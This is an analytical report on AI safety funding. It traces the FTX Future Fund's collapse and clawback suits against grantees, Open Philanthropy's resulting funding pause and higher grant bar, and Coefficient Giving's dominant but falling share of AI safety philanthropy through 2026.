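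By mid-June the FTX Future Fund (2022) had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only $20 million, or 15% of the money:

| Source of the grant | AI grants | AI money | All money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 60 | $11m | $31m |
| Open call | 15 | $5m | $27m |
| Fund staff | 1 | about $4m | $73m |

The AI figures in the last row are the totals minus the other two rows. Regrantors made four fifths of the AI grants, so the field relied on regranting, the fund's most unusual program.

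In November a news report on the ties between FTX and Bankman-Fried's trading firm led customers to withdraw their money, much of which FTX had already spent. The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday, November 10 (Fortune, 2022). Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues wrote in their resignation letter that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day (U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law and Order*). By contrast, MacArthur had given its nuclear grantees almost three years to prepare for its withdrawal.

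### How much of the money was for AI safety?

The largest published figure for FTX's AI funding overstates its support for AI safety. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, The New York Times found that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. But $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic, an AI developer, which leaves about $30 million for the others. FTX received shares in return for the investment, and its bankrupt estate could sell them without asking Anthropic to repay anything. Anthropic also spends money on much besides safety research.

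An estimate based on the Future Fund's grant database agrees well with this. It puts the fund's AI safety grants at about $32 million from February to August 2022, leaving out later grants on the assumption that recipients would have to return them.

Even $32 million probably overstates what AI safety researchers received, because a grant database lists what a funder has agreed to pay, and large grants often arrive in installments. For example, another Bankman-Fried charity awarded the news organization ProPublica a $5 million grant. ProPublica received the first payment in February 2022, but the payments due in 2023 and 2024 were on hold (Fortune, 2022). An AI safety group in the same position would have lost most of its grant, but the database would still have shown the full amount.

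The loss was much larger relative to what people had expected. If the Future Fund had reached $1 billion a year, with 15% going to AI, the field would have received $150 million annually. The fund never firmly promised this, but some people had presumably begun planning their careers around it.

The collapse also affected nuclear weapons policy, the previous case. The Future Fund had given Longview Philanthropy $15 million, partly for work in that field, in the same year that Longview was preparing to replace some of MacArthur's money.

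### Clawbacks

American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover money that a company gave away in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if the company either meant to defraud its creditors or was insolvent and received too little in return. This applies even if the recipient did nothing wrong. The Future Fund existed for less than nine months, so all its grants fell within the two-year period.

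Charities have little protection under these rules. In 1998 Congress shielded some donations by individuals, but not those by companies. The gap is sensible because the owner of a failing company could otherwise give its remaining money to favorite causes and leave the creditors with nothing.

Effective Ventures, the British and American charities that then housed the careers organization 80,000 Hours and several other effective altruism projects, repaid the most. The total was $26,786,503, equal to everything the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates* (December 2023). The American charity agreed to pay more than $22.5 million of this (Cameron 2023, *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations*). The British one returned $4,246,503, according to a Charity Commission statement quoted in *Habryka's Quick takes*.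 Most of this money wasn't for AI safety research.

Effective Ventures then decided to break up into separate legal entities, one for each project. Its leaders said that the events after FTX's collapse had made the drawbacks of centralization much clearer.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university researchers, also returned all its FTX money after settlement proceedings. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), the FTX estate asked the court in October 2023 for a subpoena to find out more about payments to the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco that had received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022.

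Lightcone Infrastructure runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish. Habryka, who leads it, wrote that Lightcone had received around $4 million in FTX grants and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. Lightcone offered the FTX estate about $700,000, which was most of its assets and cash, and the estate refused without making a counteroffer.

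On May 13, 2024, the estate sued Lightcone and its parent charity, the Center for Applied Rationality. The docket, PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), lists the claim as fraudulent transfer, a legal term for money a debtor wrongly gave away that doesn't imply fraud by the recipient. The estate wanted about $5 million, including a $1 million property deposit that Habryka said Lightcone had never owned. It also complained that Lightcone had ignored its messages in 2023. Habryka replied that every lawyer he interviewed had advised him to wait, and that he now thought this had been a mistake.

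Lightcone Infrastructure had tried to raise money for repayment, but Open Philanthropy declined to pay for any settlement, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the programmer Jaan Tallinn, gave barely enough to cover existing debts. Lightcone ran out of money in early 2023 and stayed in the red until about the third quarter. Late in 2024, it published *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, asking the public for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months.

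People disagreed about what a grantee in this position owed. Habryka argued that the law is unfair to nonprofits that have already spent a grant as the donor intended. A commenter on his account replied that the charity had at least achieved something with the money, while FTX's customers had received nothing for it. That seems a strong argument for returning money a charity still holds, but a weaker one when repayment would have to come from other donors, as it would have for Lightcone.

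The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, so its deadline came in November 2024. White, who writes a newsletter on cryptocurrency, counted more than thirty suits filed within a few days that month, several against political committees and nonprofits. After the deadline, American grantees that the estate had not sued were generally safe unless they had signed an agreement to extend it. A demand letter alone did not extend it. Some other countries allow more time to sue, but the estate had little reason to pursue a small grant abroad.

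Disputes already in court continued after the deadline. In January 2026 FTX's recovery trust was trying to stop a former employee from sending $650,000 of his bonus to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. The judge ruled against the trust, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Can Give Bonus to Effective Altruism Group* (2026).

### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy had no money invested in FTX, but on November 10, the day the Future Fund's staff resigned, it paused most new commitments in AI safety, biosecurity and effective altruism community-building. It called this work longtermist, meaning that the work aims to benefit people far in the future. Open Philanthropy would still pay existing grantees what it had promised them, and it could approve urgent requests that were clearly good enough. It expected the pause to last about a month, but it lasted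 about seven weeks.

Open Philanthropy needed time to decide on a new funding bar, the lowest expected value for money at which it would make a grant. If FTX's former grantees all applied to Open Philanthropy, it would have many more projects to consider and would have to refuse a larger share of them.

Soon afterwards, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people affected by the collapse. They could apply if they had never received the money FTX promised them, or if they had received it and wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy took the benefits of stability into account, but it judged these applicants by roughly the same standard as everyone else and warned that it might reject a sizeable fraction of them.

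Some grantees wanted Open Philanthropy to guarantee their clawback costs instead. A guarantee looked cheap because the estate might never sue most of them, and it would have let people continue working without keeping their grants in reserve. One commenter objected that it could lead to more lawsuits, because an estate is more likely to sue when it knows someone can pay. Open Philanthropy said it did not expect to offer a guarantee.

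### The ranking of past grants

To set the new bar, Open Philanthropy ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made over the previous 18 months, along with some by FTX's funders. Team leaders ranked their own teams' grants using rough estimates and intuition, and Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, merged the lists. They sometimes split a large grant, since the first $1 million for a project may do more good than the second. They then divided the list into tiers and calculated the cost of funding everything in each tier and the tiers above it.

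The budget came from a calculation of how fast Open Philanthropy could spend its capital. If investments return a fraction *i* a year after inflation, and a funder wants its capital to last *n* years, it can spend this fraction of the starting amount each year:

*i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−*n*)

At a 5% return, this rate is about 8% for 20 years and 5.5% for 50 years. Open Philanthropy wanted room to roughly double its longtermist spending before reaching the 20-year rate, and it assumed that longtermist work would receive 30–50% of its total funds.

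The results appeared at the end of January 2023 in Open Philanthropy's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. Under the new policy, it would fund everything in the fourth tier or better. It would fund fifth-tier grants only under certain conditions, for instance if they took little time to investigate. The percentages are shares of the money in its own past grants:

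| Result under the new bar | Share of past grant money |
|---|---|
| Would clearly qualify | about 40% |
| Would qualify at least under conditions | about 70% |
| Point estimate of what it would fund | 55% |

The point estimate is that 45% of the money would have gone unspent if Open Philanthropy had applied the new bar from the start. These figures cover biosecurity and community-building as well as AI safety, so the share for AI safety alone could be quite different.

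Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, so the 45% doesn't represent a budget cut either. It expected to move money from weaker projects to stronger ones that had lost FTX's support or had only just applied. A former FTX grantee could therefore gain Open Philanthropy's funding while an older grantee lost it. In the formula for dependence, such a swap adds nothing to *r*, the fraction of the lost money that other funders replace.

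Several organizations, including Lightcone and Rethink Priorities, said they would be happy for Open Philanthropy to publish their tiers, which could have helped other donors find good projects just below the bar. One commenter warned that the ranking was done so quickly that it could be off by a tier in either direction. Since 30% of the money was in the fifth tier, a one-tier error could decide whether many projects survived, and publishing the tiers might have made other donors trust them too much. Telling each grantee its own tier privately would have avoided most of this problem.

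### Should the bar have risen so much?

Some of Open Philanthropy's critics argued that it should spend more after a shock like the FTX collapse, because each extra dollar should then achieve more. Benjamin Todd later made a similar argument about nuclear security. A funder that expects new donors in a few years also has reason to spend faster now, because good projects will find money more easily later.

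The opposing view was that FTX's approval did not prove a project was good, and that a replacement grant might keep a weak project going for another year or more while it looked for donors it would never find. One commenter suggested giving people whose projects had lost all their funding three months of money so they could look for other work.

Both sides had a point, and Open Philanthropy did some of what each wanted. It kept its budget steady while refusing weaker projects, and separately recommended $753,162 to help individual Future Fund grantees change careers. But its plan left room for spending to double, so it could have afforded to lower its funding standards for a year or two. It chose not to because it expected the number of good projects to grow faster than its capital.

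### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, also raised its bar at the end of 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022, assuming their ratings were consistent over time. The 28% appears to be a share of grants, whereas Open Philanthropy's 45% is a share of dollars, so the lower figure doesn't show that the smaller fund was more lenient.

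The higher bar wasn't enough to balance its budget. By July 2023 it had about $990,000 in reserve and had been spending around $1 million a month. It put the bottom 40% of the grants that had passed the new bar on hold until it could raise more money.

In early 2022 the fund gave $200,000 to three engineers building Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Linchuan Zhang, who had recommended the grant, wrote in notes on it in June 2023 that the same sum was now arguably much more costly, because so much other funding had gone. Oliver Habryka, also a manager of the fund, wondered whether to pay researchers less. The fund had often used 30% below an industry salary as a guide. Lower stipends would let it support more people and handle the next shock more easily, but some talented researchers would leave.

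### How much was due to FTX?

Open Philanthropy gave other reasons for its higher funding bar besides FTX. Its available capital had fallen, especially because Meta's stock had dropped. Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, co-founded Facebook, now Meta, although Meta stock made up less of the portfolio than some people assumed. The number of people working on longtermist projects was also growing.

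Most of the rise in Open Philanthropy's bar for grants must have come from stronger competition for much the same budget, because it expected its total grants to stay level or rise. If it had raised the bar simply because it had less money, that total should have fallen. The fall in Meta stock still made things worse, because with more capital Open Philanthropy could have expanded the budget to meet the new demand.

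It is harder to say how much of the competition came from FTX's former grantees. The Long-Term Future Fund's records help a little:

| Period | Applications a month |
|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | 35 |
| 2022 | 69 |
| Early 2023 | 90 |

The first increase, of 34 applications a month, happened mostly while the Future Fund was still operating, so displaced FTX grantees can explain at most a small part of it. They may explain more of the next increase, of 21 a month, although worry about AI was also growing quickly in early 2023. Well over half of the total increase would probably have happened without the collapse. The Future Fund may even have caused some of it by encouraging people to enter the field.

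The Long-Term Future Fund's money problems had another cause. Open Philanthropy, the fund's largest donor, had provided about 45% of its funding in 2022, but the two organizations wanted to become more independent of each other. In 2023 Open Philanthropy switched to a temporary matching scheme, giving $2 for every $1 from small donors, up to $3.5 million. The fund was losing part of its regular support within a year of FTX's collapse.

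### AI safety grants from 2021 to 2024

Grant databases give fairly good totals for 2023 and 2024. The 2022 column is my rough reconstruction:

| AI safety grants | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $50m–$65m | $46m | $64m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $12m | $30m | $13m |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $6m | $4m | $4m |
| FTX Future Fund | $32m | 0 | 0 |
| Total | $100m–$115m | $80m | $81m |

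The lower figure for Open Philanthropy in 2022 is about its yearly average since 2017. The higher one is what it would have given if the field's total fell by 30% in 2023, in line with one projection made that July. For the two smaller funds, I assumed that two thirds of their grant money went to AI safety, as in later years. The totals leave out spending on the AI companies' own safety teams. They also count some money twice, because the larger funders gave to the Long-Term Future Fund as well.

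On these figures, the Future Fund supplied 28–32% of the grants in 2022, and the total fell by 20–30% the next year. If Open Philanthropy gave $50 million in 2022, the other funders replaced about 38% of the loss, almost entirely because the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave much more in 2023. If Open Philanthropy gave $65 million, they replaced nothing, and *r* was slightly negative. The result depends mostly on Open Philanthropy's 2022 total, which is uncertain. Its totals are erratic from year to year because a few very large grants dominate them.

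The Future Fund didn't exist in 2021. If the other three funders gave about as much that year as in 2022, the total was between $68 million and $83 million, so the collapse returned AI safety funding to roughly its 2021 level. But by 2023 the field had many more people looking for grants.

The recovery in 2024 came partly from new sources. The US National Science Foundation, OpenAI and several smaller funders added about $30 million, almost exactly what the Future Fund had given. This brought the total to $111 million, about the same as in 2022. Some of this new money was unlikely to last. OpenAI's $10 million, for instance, came from a single grant program.

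### Who was lost?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who left AI safety after the collapse, but the pattern of the grants suggests where the damage was greatest.

Individuals were the most exposed to the collapse. Across all causes, 119 of the Future Fund's first 262 grants were for less than $50,000, and regrantors made 110 of these. The small grants included more than 20 of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to spend a summer on research, mostly in AI safety. Someone living on such a grant has no reserves and often no employer. Yet all 119 grants together cost only about $2 million, so another funder could easily have replaced them if it had known whom to support. Open Philanthropy's $753,162 for career changes was large by comparison, though it paid some people to move on and not necessarily to continue their work.

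After November 2022, more than 100 regrantors who had been looking for promising researchers for the Future Fund no longer had budgets. For new projects, these regrantors were harder to replace than the money. The fund's staff said they would not have known about most of the projects the regrantors found. Five new grantmaking bodies started in 2023, some using regrantors or quick applications, and together committed about $9 million. Much of that may have come from existing donors. One of the new bodies, Lightspeed Grants, had $5 million and received about 600 applications.

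By the middle of 2023, funders of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, were reporting that they were short of money. For several years before that, they had mostly complained of a shortage of good projects. A founder with a promising idea would have found it harder to get money in the spring of 2023 than a year earlier, even though the danger from AI was attracting far more attention by then.

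Established groups did better, although clawbacks hurt them more than they hurt individuals because the estate had more to gain by pursuing them. The Center for AI Safety was still operating when FTX sought its records. Lightcone survived a period without money, and Effective Ventures' projects continued after it repaid everything. These organizations had other donors, and their staff could negotiate with lawyers and apply for new grants.

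Its connection with FTX also damaged the reputation of effective altruism, which had close ties to many AI safety groups. In 2023, Zhang thought ties to the movement had gone from a mild advantage to a moderate liability for people trying to influence American regulators. That judgment came from a grant on prediction markets, but people working on AI policy were approaching some of the same officials.

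## How much does AI safety depend on Coefficient Giving?

Coefficient Giving will probably supply a little over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in 2026. Its share was around 70% in 2025, and it has fallen because funding from other donors has grown even faster than Coefficient's. Most of Coefficient's money comes from one couple, who in 2024 stopped funding several areas, including some that Coefficient's staff still wanted to support.

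### Where the money comes from

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no full-time staff and relies on Coefficient and on GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to find and check its grants. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy inflection point conversation Cari Tuna*, Tuna explains that the couple set up a separate organization instead of hiring foundation staff because they always intended other donors to use the research too.

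Other donors still give much less than Moskovitz and Tuna. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Moskovitz and Tuna provided roughly four fifths. They plan to give away the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes, so their funding will eventually end, but the deadline is much looser than the fifteen years the Whitaker Foundation gave biomedical engineers.

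On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving and turned its program areas into funds that any large donor can join. Donors can also choose from a list of grants or get help with the paperwork (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its two earlier multi-donor funds were for lead poisoning and economic growth. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over about two years on its advice, mostly for global health. So when it changed its name, its work with other donors had probably done little to spread the cost of AI safety.

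### How it decides

Coefficient compares causes by how many individuals they affect and how deeply, how little other philanthropists spend on them, and how much additional funding could achieve. Within a cause, it looks for the most expected good per dollar. Nobody can measure a small fall in the chance of an AI catastrophe, so the staff rely more on ranking and judgment than on formal calculation for AI grants.

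They also try to equalize returns by moving money to wherever the next dollar would do more good. In practice they do this within areas and only sometimes between them. A grantee could therefore lose support because better projects had appeared elsewhere, even if its own work was as good as before. Coefficient also considers how much others spend, so a large new donor to AI safety would give it a reason to spend less there. So far it has instead been expanding AI safety groups, because it expects a wave of new donors and wants the groups to be ready to use their money.

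Coefficient Giving now makes grant decisions faster and with fewer people. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, according to the funder's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, Coefficient Giving approved $10 million to help him establish an institute. A recruitment notice, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. By comparison, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Schmidt Sciences and Manifund together gave about $31 million in 2025.

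### Its share of the money

The most recent list of funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a platform for funding public proposals, updated on November 1. Many of the amounts are best guesses, and the totals below are sums of the listed amounts.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
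| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
| Total | $566m | $1,852m |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The August edition gave nearly the same shares, 72% and 56%. The 2026 figure depends heavily on the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. In June the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but by November it had not published a list of them. Without the foundation's $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62%.

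Coefficient accounted for 70% of the grants counted in 2024, excluding $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI, which are not philanthropists. Including them lowers its share to 57%, or $63.6 million of $111.2 million.

The $63.6 million is also much too low to compare with later years. Coefficient says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up the field's institutions). Using that figure raises its 2024 share to 78%. The 2024 list also left out Longview, which gave somewhat less than $30 million that year, and including it lowers the share to about 68%. So Coefficient probably supplied around 70% or a little more in both 2024 and 2025. Its own figures, which use the same measure for both years, show its giving doubling from $168 million to $351 million, whereas the published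 lists make it look as if it rose more than sixfold.

Coefficient's public database is incomplete and includes some grants outside AI safety. For 2025, Manifund added the $324 million listed under Coefficient's AI fund to $85 million from a broader fund for catastrophic risks. Replacing that sum with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million puts Coefficient's share of the total at 69%. For 2026, the database listed only $287 million from the same two funds by the autumn, although Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. The database didn't include Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution.

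Some money appears in the table more than once. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants itself, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund. These overlaps are small. Moskovitz's gifts through other funders matter slightly more. They include $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and about $5 million for the first round of Lightcone Commons. If all of Coefficient's AI money came from Good Ventures, he and Tuna would account for 56% of the 2026 total.

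Coefficient's share would be slightly larger if the count excluded what other funders spend outside AI. Macroscopic's $100 million covers everything it funds, including animal welfare, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that only about 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money that year went to AI.

The $1 billion is the total of Coefficient's commitments, many of which span several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are untrustworthy, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three years. If Coefficient stopped making new grants but honored its existing commitments, groups like these would have some time to adjust.

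Funders other than Coefficient Giving expect to give $852 million in 2026, more than the whole field received in 2025. The field would therefore have more money than it had a year earlier even if it lost Coefficient, but it would also have many more salaries to pay, as it did after FTX collapsed.

### Companies and governments

AI companies also pay for safety research, and including their spending lowers Coefficient's share. One estimate from 2023 put the cost of the safety teams at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture at $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. This was the number of researchers times their average pay, doubled to cover other costs. It probably left out much of the cost of computing.

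The British government announced £100 million for its AI taskforce in 2023, and a rough guess at the time put its spending at $20 million a year. Adding both amounts to the 2024 total changes the result as follows:

| Coefficient's share in 2024 | Original list | With company teams and the taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Using $63.6m for Coefficient | 57% | 39% |
| Using $168m for Coefficient | 78% | 63% |

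There is no comparable estimate for 2026, but companies must be spending far more now, since some safety researchers could earn millions of dollars a year at the largest ones. If companies and governments together spend $1 billion on safety, Coefficient's share would be 35%. The chipmaker Nvidia has committed computing power worth $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That commitment alone would lower the 54% to 53%.

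The lower percentages are of little use for judging how much independent groups depend on Coefficient Giving. A company's safety budget pays its own employees and isn't available to a nonprofit that has lost a grant. Companies also have little reason to fund research that might lead to stricter regulation of them. The 54% figure is more useful for independent groups, though it may still be too low for those that don't want money from an AI company or its foundation.

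### Could anyone else become the majority funder?

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that the number of funders in a field is a poor measure of how concentrated its funding is. He would instead ask whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and he thinks that for many of Coefficient's grantees, none could. He recalls strategy meetings at which organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan, so dependence may affect their decisions even while the funding continues. Lewars would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, because he runs an advisory firm and a small fund, but the size of recent grants supports his argument.

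Redwood's grant is worth at least $35 million a year, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to 88 recipients in 2025. Epoch's is worth about $23 million a year. Kairos, which supports university groups and trains people for the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. A new majority funder for all three groups would have to provide more than half of this money, or over $41 million a year. A few funders could afford that in 2026, but they would have to give up other plans.

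A researcher who needs only $50,000 has more options, since almost any funder could provide it, but some of those funders depend on Coefficient too. In September 2026, Coefficient handed its program for people changing careers to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. Applicants now go through BlueDot, but they could still lose their funding if Coefficient withdrew.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

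In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also stopped planning to enter new causes in the near term. Good Ventures had already told the affected grantees, and it stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was cutting. A commenter on *An update from Good Ventures* named wild animals, all invertebrates (including farmed shrimp), gene editing and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally). The cuts also covered efforts to build the rationality community, a movement concerned with clear thinking that has close ties to AI safety. Open Philanthropy later decided to move its funding for university groups elsewhere, partly because Good Ventures wanted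 fewer and less demanding programs.

The official reason for the cuts was that Good Ventures had spread its leaders' time and energy too thin. Some readers suspected that the real reason was fear of bad publicity. One pointed out that most recent press criticism concerned areas that would keep their funding. Moskovitz replied that reputation was only part of it, and that "energy, attention, stress, political influence" were scarcer than money. He had cut the areas that he had little conviction in and that seemed likely to cause the most trouble. He felt responsible for everything he funded, couldn't know every grantee, and did not "sufficiently trust" Open Philanthropy's judgment to leave the decisions to its staff.

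That last reason matters most for grantees. Coefficient chooses which grants to recommend, but Good Ventures can rule out a whole group of them for reasons unrelated to expected good per dollar. Moskovitz accepted that he might be giving up valuable work. Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure complained that the policy ruled out certain methods and associations, even for groups working on problems that Good Ventures still cared about. He also reported that people were becoming more cautious about what they did and said. Moskovitz conceded this effect but said he had not intended it.

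Habryka and Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more funders. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had discouraged his earlier work on systems that would help new donors give. Moskovitz regretted the lost time and wrote that when FTX arrived, it had felt as if the field was finally getting several large funders. Open Philanthropy responded to the announcement by speeding up its plans to advise other donors, so the 2024 exits contributed to the 2025 reorganization.

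Other funders replaced some of the lost money, but how much depended on the subject. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, lost funding for its work on invertebrates and wild animals. According to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, the Navigation Fund promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' work on insects through 2026, but the organization's other invertebrate and wild animal projects had no secure support. Rethink Priorities had raised some money for research on digital minds, but no funder had made a long-term commitment. In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was again open to funding that subject.

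### Lightcone Infrastructure

Lightcone had begun to lose Open Philanthropy's support before Good Ventures made its announcement. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) describes two grants totaling $2.96 million over two years. Most of this supported LessWrong and exploratory work, but $370,000 was an "exit grant" for Lightcone's other projects. After the 2024 decision, Good Ventures would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone, although Habryka believed most Open Philanthropy staff working on AI safety thought LessWrong was well worth supporting.

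The loss came after FTX had collapsed, while Lightcone was repaying part of an advance that had helped it settle with the FTX estate. Until it repaid that part, it would receive only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund's process recommended for it. Habryka estimated, very roughly, that one sixth of Lightcone's 2022 funding was still available. Lightcone's spending had already fallen from $8 million a year to $3 million.

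Lightcone turned to its readers for money, and by January 2025 its public appeal had raised over $2.1 million. This was short of its $3 million goal but just above the $2 million it thought it needed to avoid closing or making very deep cuts. It also earned about $1.8 million in 2024 by renting out Lighthaven, its conference campus in Berkeley. For 2026, Lightcone needed around $2 million more and expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million. The donation page for its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* shows $1,457,155.

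The first appeal raised more than Open Philanthropy's grants, which had averaged $1.48 million a year. Measured against those grants alone, *r* was above 1, though the donations also had to replace other lost funders. Lightcone replaced the grants without finding a new majority funder, a possibility Lewars's test doesn't account for. But it runs a website with about three million readers a year and owns a building it can rent out. A technical research group usually has neither and would struggle to raise $2 million from the public every winter.

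Some of Moskovitz's money has since come back to projects run by Lightcone. In July 2026 Habryka launched Lightcone Commons, which recommends grants on behalf of several donors. Moskovitz was tentatively listed as contributing about $5 million to its first round. The money is for other organizations, but Lightcone normally charges donors a 3% fee, with a discount for the largest. If the round distributes the expected $45 million, Lightcone could earn up to $1.35 million in fees, including at most $150,000 from Moskovitz.

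## Who could replace Coefficient Giving if it cut its AI safety grants?

No existing funder could replace Coefficient Giving within a year, and all of them together would struggle to cover half of its grants. Anthropic's founders and staff own enough stock to replace those grants many times over, but most of them can't give their shares away until 2027, and nobody knows how much will go to AI safety. Technical researchers could apply to several other funders, but groups that criticize AI companies or governments would have few options.

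Coefficient expects to commit $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and the other funders on the November list expect to give $852 million. They would have to give 2.2 times as much to replace all of Coefficient's grants, or 59% more to replace half. In August they planned to give only about $780 million, so they would have had to give 2.3 times as much to replace all the grants, or 64% more to replace half. If Coefficient cut all its grants and the others added nothing, the field would keep 46% of its funding. Without the OpenAI Foundation, whose money some groups may not want, it would keep 38%.

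### The existing funders

Longview Philanthropy could probably respond first. It directed more than twice as much money in 2025 as in 2024, and in August it had 13 people working on AI safety, the largest team outside Coefficient. Its total for 2026 is hard to predict. The August forecast of $350 million, which came from doubling its growth in the first half of the year, had fallen to $200 million by November. Longview doesn't own most of this money, so it would have to persuade the donors it advises to give more. But it can also grow by finding new donors, and it doesn't depend on a single fortune.

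The OpenAI Foundation has far larger plans. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, its chair, Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year for all its programs, as a start on a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and AI resilience. But AI resilience is much broader than AI safety. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, the program's head, Zaremba, divides it into cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, AI's effects on young people, and protection against engineered pandemics.

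If the foundation split its expected $250 million for 2026 evenly among these four areas, model safety would receive about $63 million. If half of the $25 billion went to AI resilience over ten years, the same split would give model safety about $310 million a year, just under a third of what Coefficient now commits. The foundation hasn't published either split, so both figures are rough. It also funds many other causes, including 163 community nonprofits to which it awarded $50 million in October, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026).

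Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give $100 million in 2026, up from $30 million. Its AI grants focus on misuse, cooperation between advanced AI systems, and the welfare of AI systems. It also funds animal welfare and work on democracy. Macroscopic could replace Coefficient in the subjects it already supports, but it would have to change its strategy to fund other groups.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the best prospect for groups that want to restrict AI. Jaan Tallinn, who finances most of it, favors liability laws, speed limits on AI development, certification of data centers and off-switches. The fund expects to give $64 million in 2026, but $29 million of that comes from Dustin Moskovitz, so it would have only $35 million if he left AI safety altogether. It is also slow, and groups that applied between April and July 2026 had to wait until the autumn for a decision. Lightcone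 Commons, which uses the same evaluation process, allowed two months for its first round and aims to hold four rounds a year.

Schmidt Sciences, Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation, mostly supports academic researchers. It made 27 AI safety grants worth $10 million in 2025 and may give $20 million in 2026. A university laboratory could find it a good substitute for Coefficient, but Schmidt Sciences would have to give fifty times that $20 million to replace $1 billion a year. Its wider AI program also focuses more on advancing AI and applying it to useful problems than on safety.

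### Anthropic's founders and staff

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock in the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, described the pledge in a January 2026 essay, and Anthropic repeated it in the filing for its stock market listing, which became public on October 26. Together, the founders held about 1.69 billion shares. Their pledges were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private share price (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*), and $112 billion at the $83 price at which Anthropic sold shares to the public in November.

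Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the filing describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders haven't decided how much they will give in any year, or to whom.

Employees have pledged stock too. About half of them take part in a program in which Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving staff give, and one for every share from newer staff. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price of $87.64 on November 23, the three sources were worth about $262 billion:

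| Source | Value | When it could reach charities |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118bn | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $70bn | Mostly from about May 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | No timetable |

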